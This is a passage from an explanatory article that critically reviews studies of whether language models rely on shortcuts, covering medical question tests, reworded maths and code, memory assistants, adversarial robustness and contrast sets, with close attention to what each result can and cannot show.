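Three of these methods gained about 9 points on the problems with the distraction, roughly three quarters of SWEET's gain of 11.8. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from something that shorter reasoning can fix. The models may have abandoned good solutions as they kept reasoning, or run into the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Chain-of-Draft has the smallest relative loss, but only because it made the models much worse on the original problems, so a researcher who compared only relative losses would wrongly pick it as the best repair.

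A repair that makes the mistakes disappear doesn't prove that the model relied on the suspected cue, because the repair may have prevented the mistakes in some other way. Retraining against magnet options is similarly inconclusive, since it may have taught the models the opposite shortcut.

Fu and colleagues found better evidence in the text the models wrote. They extracted one direction by having a model process the same reasoning text after each version of the problem, and another by comparing the solutions it wrote freely. Removing the first direction cut the share of answers that repeated wording from the irrelevant condition by 77.5%, compared with 0.6% for the second. Removing the first direction therefore seems to act specifically on the use of irrelevant conditions, whereas removing the second mainly reduces needless rethinking.

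It is still unclear whether that use is a learned shortcut. Plausibly, the models trained on many school problems in which every number matters, and so learned to use every number they are given. Because that rule would help on ordinary school problems, removing it should lower accuracy there somewhat, just as averaging did in the maths-grading task. Results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems, weakly support this. In the two models that Fu and colleagues feature in their main comparison, removing the first direction lowered accuracy on the original problems from 87.5% to 85.8% (32 billion parameters) and from 73.5% to 70.2% (8 billion parameters). Removing the second direction raised accuracy slightly in both. The differences are small and could have other explanations, but counting how often the training problems contain an unneeded number would test this one directly.

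## What do these tests show about current language models?

Matton and colleagues could tie a model's mistakes to one cue because they had planted it. Outsiders can't do that with the models most people use, and their developers rarely publish the training data. A test can still support claim (a), that such a model depends on some surface feature. Claim (b), that it learned to do so from a link in its training data, is much harder to check, and claim (c), that it will fail where the link breaks, is hard to test until someone has identified the link. Recent studies of medical questions, mathematics and code mostly claim only (a), though some claim more.

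### Medical questions with the options shuffled

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, such as what the diagnosis is. It used 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Shuffling the answer options changes neither the meaning of a question nor the right answer. Yet when the images were withheld, shuffling lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points for GPT-5, 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.3 for o3. The table converts the percentages into numbers of right answers.

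| Model | No image, original order | No image, shuffled | With image, original order | With image, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 56 | 116 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 58 | 118 | 123 |
| o3 | 66 | 55 | 108 | 112 |
| o4-mini | 59 | 59 | 103 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that models without an image fall back on the position of the options. But after the options were shuffled, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without images and eight more right with them. The paper attributes the gains partly to chance, which could also explain losses of that size. Suppose shuffling made 20 of GPT-5's right answers wrong and 10 of its wrong answers right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. Three models moved in the same direction, which is some evidence for the conclusion,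 but o4-mini lost nothing, and GPT-4o scored so low because it often refused to answer without an image.

The shuffling test therefore gives weak support for (a) when the image is missing, and hardly any when the image is present, which is how a doctor would use the model. It doesn't establish (b). The right answers were spread roughly evenly across the answer positions, so always favouring one letter would not have helped on these questions.

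The paper's other accuracy tests remove or swap evidence, so a changed answer means something different in each. On a larger set of 743 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% when the images were removed. A model should do worse with less evidence, but GPT-5 still did surprisingly well. Even on the 175 questions that need the image, it got 37.7% right without one, compared with the 20% it would get by guessing.

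Another test helps explain that 37.7%. Gu and colleagues replaced wrong options with answers taken from other questions, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%, the chance rate for five options, and Gemini's fell to 17.1%. A model that had memorised the correct answer would still have recognised it among the new options, so the models' advantage seems to come from the original options as a set. Exam writers may create wrong answers by varying the correct one, which would give it the most in common with the other options. With images present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

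The last of these tests replaced each question's image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy on 40 questions fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that had learned to pair each kind of image with its diagnosis should do well on this test, since the new image would lead it to the new answer. Accuracy would fall if the model ignored the image and kept its old answer, or if the new images were harder to interpret, which the paper acknowledges is possible. Counting how often the models kept the old answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

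### Cues inside the options

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, searched six collections of medical image questions for cues in the options that could give away the answer. A panel of open models averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options.

They then took 306 questions whose right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the wrong ones, and edited the options so that the right answer no longer stood out. Each model answered both versions 20 times. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. The models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edit had only made the question more confusing, the models should have chosen the untouched wrong options more often too.

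This test is much better evidence for (a) than the shuffling test, because it specifies the cue, repeats the runs and shows which wrong options the models chose. However, an editor who makes a wrong option longer and more specific may also make it more believable for reasons other than length. Reviewers found 142 of 150 sampled edits to the options medically valid, but a valid edit can still make a wrong answer more tempting.

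Wang and colleagues also establish half of (b), that the link exists in the questions. On one collection, a simple program given only the options and some information about their form and source answered 57.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Guides to exam writing have long warned against making the right answer the longest, so the same link probably exists in much of the text that models learn from, though nobody outside the companies that train the models can count how often. As for (c), the models failed more often once the cue was gone, but they lost only 6.6 points on questions chosen for having it, so they must usually rely on something else to answer.

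The paper ends with a set of 1,000 questions meant to be free of such cues. Models scored 5.2% on it without images and 12.3% with the options alone. Those scores are oddly low, since a model with no cues should do about as well as guessing, which is roughly 20% with five options. Either the models often declined to answer, or the selection favoured questions that models tend to get wrong. In both cases, we can't tell from the low scores how many cues remain.

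The wording of patients' own messages can carry information, as with the frightened patient whose chest felt tight. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) rewrote real patients' questions in neutral medical language and asked several models for possible diagnoses. The lists became shorter and more plausible, but they left out more of the most likely and most dangerous conditions. This supports (a) for some feature of the patients' wording. But the rewriting removes many features at once, and some of them may be evidence about the illness. In a separate pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, adding an anxious sentence or switching to the first person had smaller effects than removing symptoms or changing the question format.

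### When only the answer is reworded

A crude scoring rule can make a model look far more sensitive to prompt templates than it is, and the wording of the answer options can cause a similar problem. If a test scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its text, an option with unfamiliar wording is at a disadvantage.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this disadvantage by training pairs of small models on the same material in different words. One model in a pair learned from English text and the other from a Spanish translation of it. Another model learned from English that had been translated into Spanish and back. On a set of easy science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the two had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, which suggests they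 had learned about the same amount.

The researchers next replaced each right answer with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability, and left the wrong answers unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 8 points in the smallest English model and 14 in the two larger ones, which were tested on a harder set of questions. The researchers conclude that the models had learned many of the answers they appeared to get wrong.

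A gain in accuracy when only the right answer gets several wordings doesn't show that the models knew the answers they had missed. Suppose wording shifts an answer's log-probability at random, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of six wordings will then average about 1.27σ above a typical one, whether or not the model knows the answer. When only the wrong options got this advantage, accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points. By the same reasoning, that drop would mean the models hadn't known many of the answers they got right.

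ParaEval, the method that Janeiro and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem. It gives every option up to six wordings and scores each option by its highest-scoring wording. With this method, the gap between models trained on the same material shrank from more than 2 points to less than 1. Janeiro and colleagues also found that wording had a similar effect on open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

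This study supports (a), and it shows more than most studies do about where the dependence comes from, because the training texts differed only in language and wording. But these models learned which phrases are common, as language models are meant to. They did not learn that certain phrases go with right answers, so (b) fails. The dependence causes errors only because the test uses a phrase's probability as a sign of knowledge.

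### Competition problems in other words

Mathematics seems to offer a cleaner test, since a reworded problem has the same numerical answer and is easy to score. GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known earlier work, generated new versions of school problems by changing names and numbers. New numbers change the answer and sometimes make the arithmetic easier or harder, so a lower score does not always mean that a model depends on wording. Recent models of modest size still make mistakes on such problems, including the two in Fu and colleagues' main comparison.

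In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model reword all 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while keeping the numbers the same, and had another model check the rewording. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80.0% to 70.0% for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B.

On a 30-problem test, a drop of 3.3 points is one problem, and a model can easily get one fewer right when it answers the same problems again. The smaller model went from 24 right answers to 21. Even if it lost three problems after rewording and gained none, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. These drops are too small to establish even (a), though the paper presents them as confirming that models are sensitive to rewording.

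The paper mainly describes a system that connects a model to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. With this system, both models solved all 30 problems in both wordings. But the system sends failed solutions back for correction, so the final score would not drop even if a model needed several extra attempts after a rewording. The original problems are also too easy to be much use for testing the strongest models, since Claude Opus 5 solved all 30 without help.

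### Stable under rewording, but not under other edits

In some tests, rewording has little effect. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied chat assistants that keep notes about a user from earlier conversations. A model failed if it brought irrelevant notes into an answer or deferred to the user's stored beliefs on a question that called for an objective answer.

The researchers reworded the users' questions in 50 cases. The share of cases with irrelevant notes went from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of deference to stored beliefs stayed at 52% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each case accounts for two percentage points, so most of these changes are small.

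A stable average can hide changes in both directions, as with the hardware assertions that Aditi tested. GPT-5.2 had 26 failures both before and after rewording, but they may not be the same 26 cases. Gemini failed 100% of cases both times, so no case switched between passing and failing. But a case counted as a failure if any of three responses failed, so the failure rate per response could still have changed.

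Swapping in another user's notes had a far larger effect than rewording the questions. Failures through deference fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model. This edit changes the meaning of the input but preserves the answer, because an objective answer should not depend on whose notes the assistant has.

Part of the fall is automatic, because a model can't defer to a belief that is no longer in the notes. Some failures also have another cause, since five models still failed about 30% of the time on average without the notes, according to a judge that could still see them. Even so, the results support (a) for the content of the notes, and (c) in that the models often fail when a stored belief conflicts with the objective answer. They don't address (b). The rates also don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that make models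 fail.

### Running two programs to see whether they agree

With code, researchers can run the original and the rewritten program on the same inputs and compare the results, instead of asking people whether two texts mean the same. Agreement is good evidence of equivalence, but it falls short of proof. Take two ways of finding the middle of a list between positions a and b, where a is the smaller:

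(a + b) / 2 and a + (b − a) / 2.

The two versions give the same result on every list of ordinary length. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If a + b exceeds that, the first version overflows and the second does not. Tests with small numbers will not reveal this difference. If the overflow is the bug a model is supposed to find, the rewrite has removed it.

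Testing every possible input is not feasible either. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and checking a billion of them per second would take more than 580 years. Proofs of equivalence exist for particular programs, but no method can decide equivalence for all programs. Aditi could check every case only because each condition involved a small number of true and false values.

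### Rewritten programs with known flaws

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind on current models. The researchers gave agents, which are models that can search files and use tools over many steps, real programs with a known security flaw. An agent succeeded if it produced an input that triggered the flaw. The agents were tested on the original programs and on two kinds of rewrite. Natural rewrites imitate changes that developers often make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. Artificial rewrites are standard in earlier research and include renaming variables or adding code that never runs.

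The researchers ran each program's own tests, compared the original and rewritten versions on inputs collected during 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that the known flaw was still there. They also read 63 of the rewrites by hand and found 58 fully equivalent. The other five handled missing values differently, and in one of these cases the original crashed where the rewrite kept running. The automatic checks therefore missed some real differences, although the researchers argue that these could not affect the flaws under test.

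GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original programs, 36.8% on the natural rewrites and 45.0% on the artificial ones. Nine combinations of model and software averaged 32.8%, 19.1% and 26.9%, respectively. Newer and stronger models also did worse on the rewrites. Claude Mythos 5.2 lost 55% of its successes under the natural rewrites, the largest share of any model.

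The researchers chose programs whose flaws GPT-5.6 Sol had already found once, which would normally exaggerate the effect. But they reran the original programs for the comparison, and the model's success rate on them was 63.3% rather than 100%, which accounts for much of that bias. On eight programs chosen at random, its success rate still fell from 66.7% to 36.6%. The gap for six of the most harmful rewrites also stayed between 33 and 35 points, whether the researchers counted one run or averaged nine. Claim (a), that the form of the code affects the chance of success, is therefore well supported.

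How far this effect extends to other programs is less certain. Most of the success rates in the main test are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that it used ten programs with three runs each. The significance test treats the nine agents (combinations of model and software) as its sample, so it shows that the effect holds across agents but not whether it holds across programs.

The study was prompted by the observation that an agent's results often changed between neighbouring versions of a program that contained the same flaw. This is weaker evidence, because at a success rate of 63.3%, two runs on identical code will disagree 2 × 0.633 × 0.367, or 46%, of the time. Without repeated runs of each version, it is hard to tell whether a result changed because of the code or by chance.

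### A shortcut or a harder task?

A rewrite can preserve what a program does and still make it harder to understand. One pair of versions differed only in whether two related function calls were in the same file or in separate files. An agent or a person has to do more to connect the calls when they are in separate files. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 34.4% with one of three natural rewrites to 26.7% with two and 20.0% with all three, as one would expect if each rewrite adds some difficulty.

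Other results fit this explanation less well. The researchers applied four of the natural rewrites in reverse, for example by copying a shared function back into the places that used it. If a rewrite lowers success because it makes the code harder, its reverse should raise success, but the reversed rewrites lowered it too. Raising the budget to as much as four times the usual amount didn't close the gap either, and success on rewritten programs levelled off at about 42%. In 80% of the failures the researchers examined, the agent stopped with a wrong answer, and in the rest it ran out of budget.

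Memorization could explain why changes in both directions hurt performance. The original programs are public, and the models may have seen them in training, perhaps along with discussions of their flaws. Any change to the familiar text would then make the models perform worse. But memorizing particular programs is not a shortcut in the sense of a rule that applies to many inputs. Repeating the test on programs written after the models were trained would show how much of the drop in performance comes from memorization.

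The researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code before analysing it, and told it which rewrite they had used. It regained 25.9 points on the artificial rewrites and 3.5 on the natural ones. Perhaps misleading variable names do little harm once a model has been told they are unreliable, whereas a reorganised program has no single feature to ignore. If so, the model normally relies on names, but so do careful human readers, because programmers choose names to describe what a variable is for.

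The gain of 25.9 points is also larger than the average loss of 18.3 points that the artificial rewrites caused. Perhaps this test used the more harmful rewrites, or perhaps tidying up any program makes its flaws easier to find. Letting the agent rewrite the original programs in the same way would distinguish between these explanations.

None of this establishes (b), because nobody has identified a feature of the code that correlated with flaws in training. The agents do fail on the kind of code developers write every day, which matters a great deal in practice. This is not quite (c) either, since we don't know that they fail because a correlation they learned no longer holds.

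The software around a model also affects its results. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on 53.3% of the originals with Codex, 30.0% with Claude Code and 20.0% with DeepSeek's software, and it lost between 40% and 44% of its successes with each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports less consistent results: a model that is robust with one kind of software can be the most fragile with another. A shortcut is part of what a model has learned, so one would expect it to persist when the software changes. When robustness varies with the software, at least some of the fragility probably comes from how the model and software interact, for instance from which files the software shows the model first.

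### Small tests and broad claims

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar test. They rewrote 100 small programs from a standard collection of deliberately flawed code, leaving the flawed lines unchanged. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that it still behaved like the original. A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it also named the right cause. The average F1 score across ten models, none newer than 2025, fell by 26.7 points.

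Because the flaw had not changed, the authors say that any loss "directly indicates over-reliance on vulnerability-irrelevant syntactic features". But the rewrites included code that never runs, which gives a model more to process and more places to report a flaw wrongly. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the average loss shrank to 14.5 points. Distraction would explain that well, since a model told what to look for is less likely to report something else. The researchers also removed comments and function names that gave the flaw away. If the unmodified programs still had those hints, some of the loss comes from their removal. The study supports (a) for the edits taken together, but it does not isolate any single cue.

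The evidence from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, is even more limited. They took ten security flaws that older models, trained specifically for such repairs, had fixed correctly, and renamed variables in natural ways, such as "len" to "size". Between 40% and 70% of the repairs then failed, depending on the model, and they conclude that such models "heavily rely on superficial variable correlations".

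Four failures in ten cases are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. All ten repairs had originally succeeded, and some might fail after any small edit. Measuring how many would require an equally small edit that doesn't change the names.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the models relied partly on memory. They had trained on some functions from the same projects as the test cases. When the researchers kept each project entirely in training or entirely in testing, the share of repairs that exactly matched the human one fell by nearly 90%. Some of the ten successes may have been near copies of repairs the models had already seen, and new names could have been enough to disrupt their recall.

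A larger test in the paper replaced one variable name per function with a random string and scored the repairs with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a repair resembles the human one. The score of VulMaster, one of the older models, fell by 14.75%, or about 1.7 points from 11.6 out of 100. The score of the paper's own model fell by 3.39%, or about 1.1 points from 31.3. Both results support (a), but the difference in robustness between the two models is much smaller than it looks from the percentages. Neither renaming test shows that particular names went with particular repairs in the training data, as they must have for the word "correlations" to apply.

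## Does a model that withstands the attack have no shortcut?

A model can keep its answer through every meaning-preserving edit that an attack tries and still rely on a shortcut. The search may have missed an edit that would have changed the answer, the edits may have left the shortcut cue in place, or other evidence in the input may have outweighed the cue.

### How a shortcut survives the test

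An attack tests only the edits that its search can make. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, swapping single words flipped the fewest answers. Rewording a question's reference to presence or absence, without changing the meaning, flipped the most. A test limited to synonyms would have made these models look more consistent than they are. Synonym swaps also missed the sentence pattern that Shaib and colleagues had planted.

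Training a model on many kinds of edit doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a new kind. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 to apply simple rules, such as whether a string of words contains "lizard". They then trained it on strings edited in various ways. When the training included every kind of edit, the model was right more than 90% of the time on all ten rules. When they left one kind out and tested the model on it, the model still passed 90% on all ten rules if the missing kind was inserted instructions, but on only six if it was inserted spaces and three if it was formatting marks.

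An edit can also change much of the input but leave the cue intact. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave three language models 50 programming problems and deleted more and more of each description. Even with about 90% of the description gone, about 85% of the models' programs passed the original tests. But the prompt still contained the function's name. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral word, the pass rate was 65%. That figure seems to be an average over all stages of deletion, because the paper also reports that this rate collapsed once four fifths of the words were gone. A function's name is a fair clue to what it should do, so relying on it isn't clearly a shortcut. But the steady pass rate with the name in place was not evidence that the models had used the description.

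Other evidence can hide a cue's effect, as it did in the film review that scored −3.0 and didn't flip. Two shortcuts can also hide each other. Suppose the legitimate words in a review add up to −0.5, "films" adds 1.39 and another irrelevant word adds 1.0. The total is 1.89, so the model predicts "positive". Removing "films" leaves 0.50 and removing the other word leaves 0.89, so neither edit alone flips the prediction. Removing both leaves −0.5, which flips it to "negative".

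Sherburn and colleagues note that even a perfect score on altered inputs wouldn't prove that a model uses the intended rule. A model that looks for "lizard" gives the same answers as one that looks for "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk", except on strings that contain "zyrpluk" but not "lizard". Any finite set of tests fits endlessly many such rules. Most are absurd, and Sherburn and colleagues reasonably accept a rule that predicts about 90% of a model's answers on kinds of alteration the model hasn't trained on. A shortcut is more plausible than the "zyrpluk" rule, though, because it relies on a pattern that predicts the right answers in the training data.

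Test results can put an upper bound on the risk only for inputs and edits like the ones tested. If 300 randomly chosen inputs produce no flip, the true flip rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one flip in 95% of such tests. But a cue that occurs in one input in 10,000 will be missing from a random sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time.

### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

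A model that ignores its input would pass every test that uses meaning-preserving edits. The opposite failure, in which the meaning changes and the prediction should change but doesn't, therefore needs its own tests. Jia and Liang's overstability is one example. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) gives a simpler one. Researchers edited language models to store the false fact that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The models then gave "English" as her mother tongue, as intended, but they also gave "English" when asked to complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is not.

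Attackers can search for such cases. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) did so for sentiment analysis and natural language inference and found that the resulting texts also fooled commercial services from Microsoft and Google.

In Ismailov and Asanova's study, swapping a word such as "max" for "min" should have led to a different program, but about 46% of the programs still passed the tests for the original problem. It is hard to tell how many of these were mistakes, because a prompt has no clear right answer when its function name and description conflict. When the name was masked, about 34% still passed.

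Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied this failure in image classifiers and called it excessive invariance. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for an input x, o(x) the right answer, and x* the changed input. An ordinary attack looks for

f(x*) ≠ f(x) while o(x*) = o(x),

and excessive invariance is the reverse,

f(x*) = f(x) while o(x*) ≠ o(x).

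To find out what a classifier ignores, researchers built a network that can also run backwards. Its final representation of an image contains one number per class, which together determine the prediction, and many other numbers that don't affect it. They combined the class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. For a standard network, they used a search to find similar pictures.

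The change in these pictures had no size limit, and without one the definition is easy to satisfy. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that one can start from a picture of an 8 and "change" it into any picture of another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues' result is striking because nearly any content could be paired with nearly any prediction.

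Their other experiment connects excessive invariance with shortcuts. They added one pixel to each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training pictures, but got 73.8% wrong when the pixel was missing. When each digit instead had its own background texture in training, the network got 87.8% wrong once the textures were shuffled, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The planted cue was enough to classify the training pictures, so training did little to make the network learn the digits' shapes. Thickening or tilting a digit would rarely change such a model's prediction, so the shortcut would help it pass a test with harmless edits.

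Jacobsen and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the network for leaving class information in the part that the prediction ignores. Their invertible network's error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% with the pixel missing and from 73.7% to 60.0% with shuffled textures.

### Robust to changes that matter

Training a model to withstand small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Suppose that thickening the strokes of the same 3, which leaves it a 3, changes 60 pixels. A model trained to keep its answer through any change of up to 60 pixels must classify the 5 as a 3. A model trained for up to 19 pixels can avoid that mistake but may still misclassify the thicker 3, so no limit on the number of pixels guarantees the right answer for both images.

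A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. If, under some measure, every picture were closer to all the pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, one could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

They tested the effect on MNIST by altering pictures to try to turn one digit into another, then asking 40 people to label the results. A change succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a program succeeded with 37 of 100 pictures. One of the researchers, editing by hand, succeeded with 88%.

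A mathematical proof guarantees that, on 87% of the test pictures, no change within this limit can move one model from the correct original label. The model agreed with people on 63% of the program's pictures and 12% of the handmade ones. People had changed their answers on 37% and 88% of these pictures, so these are the rates one would expect from a model that never changes its answer. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change to the picture has made that label wrong.

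On the program's successful changes, a network with no special training agreed with people 51% of the time, while five robust models agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Some of these models were designed for other kinds or sizes of change, and a few dozen pictures of digits are a narrow basis for a general law. But the pattern was the same for other limits, and models trained to withstand larger changes generally did worse.

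Tramèr and colleagues also explain how a robust model can have a shortcut. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than halfway between black and white is a fairly good sign of an 8. Nearly all the pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 won't move them past halfway. A model that counts bright pixels will withstand the attack, although brightness has very little to do with being an 8. This cue is too hard to reverse, unlike a non-robust feature, so training against small changes would favour it.

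Text models can show the same trade-off. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, attacked models trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. One attack replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the prediction changed. The other replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. The table gives the success rates against RoBERTa.

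| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial training (A2T) | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Synonyms and antonyms (balanced) | 27.5% | 33.0% |

An antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so some of the antonym attack's successes aren't errors by the model. Even so, SAFER made the model much less responsive to antonyms while cutting synonym flips by two thirds. The other rows suggest that this trade-off isn't inevitable. A2T removed a third of the synonym flips with almost no loss of responsiveness to antonyms, and Chen and colleagues' own balanced method improved both figures, though it removed few synonym flips.

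### Testing both sides

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing language models with both kinds of edit. Its invariance tests use harmless edits, while its directional tests use edits that should affect the answer in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the tweet look more favourable. Neither kind of test requires knowing the right answer for the original input.

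Google's sentiment service changed its prediction for 20.8% of tweets when the testers swapped one place name for another. It also rated 34.6% of tweets as clearly more favourable after the testers added a negative phrase. Microsoft's service failed the same two tests on 7.0% and 0.8% of tweets.

CheckList's tests of names in paraphrase detection show why both kinds of test are needed. When CheckList replaced a name in both questions of a pair, BERT changed its answer in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%, so by that measure the models handled names fairly well. When it replaced the name in only one question, so that the two no longer meant the same thing, BERT still labeled 35.1% of the pairs duplicates and RoBERTa 30.1%. The error rates were about the same in a further test that kept the names and first word but rewrote the rest of a question. The models seem to give too much weight to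 shared words, whether or not those words are names.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. They take this to show only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets mostly use edits that change the right answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts made small edits by hand to examples from ten test sets, trying to leave any misleading cues unchanged. A model that relies on such a cue will then tend to repeat its old answer. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people's accuracy hardly changed (94.3% and 93.9%). On one reading test, people's scores also fell by 6.8 points, so the edited questions there may have been harder.

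Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Their clearest case is a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was right on 97 of 150 original sentences (64.7%) and 69 of the edited ones (46.0%), but it got both versions right in only 26 pairs. In another 114 pairs it got exactly one version right, which, with only two plausible choices, means it made the same choice both times. The two accuracies alone don't show this.

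*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the rating changes when the caption is paraphrased, and how far it falls when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same rating would score perfectly on the first measure but fail the second.

### Answers that survive without nouns

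Sometimes an edit removes so much that a stable answer is itself suspicious. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs in MNLI and in ANLI, a collection whose makers asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. ANLI should therefore contain fewer easy cues. For each model, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing survived:

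R = 100 × (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance).

RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Guessing gets 33.3%, so R is 39.5/54.5, or 72%. The table gives R for RoBERTa and eight language models. The last four columns are for new sentence pairs, described below.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New, MNLI style, no nouns | New, cue-free, no nouns | New, MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | New, cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
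|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

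The models that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% may be too low. Without nouns, several models gave the same answer to almost everything. Correcting for this raised DeepSeek's figure from 22% to 49%, but the researchers couldn't correct Mistral's because they couldn't see the probabilities of its answers.

Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. But it is one model, tested on 400 items per task without the correction, so it is too early to say that reasoning closes the gap between the two tasks.

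Memorisation is another possible explanation, since MNLI is old and widely copied. A model that had seen the pairs in training might recognise them even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways.

- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, Qwen was right about as often for ANLI as for MNLI.
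- They measured how probable a model found the least likely words in each item. OLMo found those in two of ANLI's three parts the most familiar, probably because these parts draw on Wikipedia.
- They searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo for exact sequences of 13 words. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from those two parts of ANLI, but only 21% of MNLI's.

So OLMo had probably seen more of ANLI's source text, yet it was much less robust on ANLI. The researchers also compared items whose premises they had found in OLMo's data with the remaining items, in 80 combinations of model, task and edit. Seven of the differences were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and they went in both directions. These checks would miss reworded copies, and the search covered only OLMo's data.

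The new sentence pairs avoid both problems. Their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models can have seen them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, and 368 pairs passed: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 cue-free and 52 naturally occurring.

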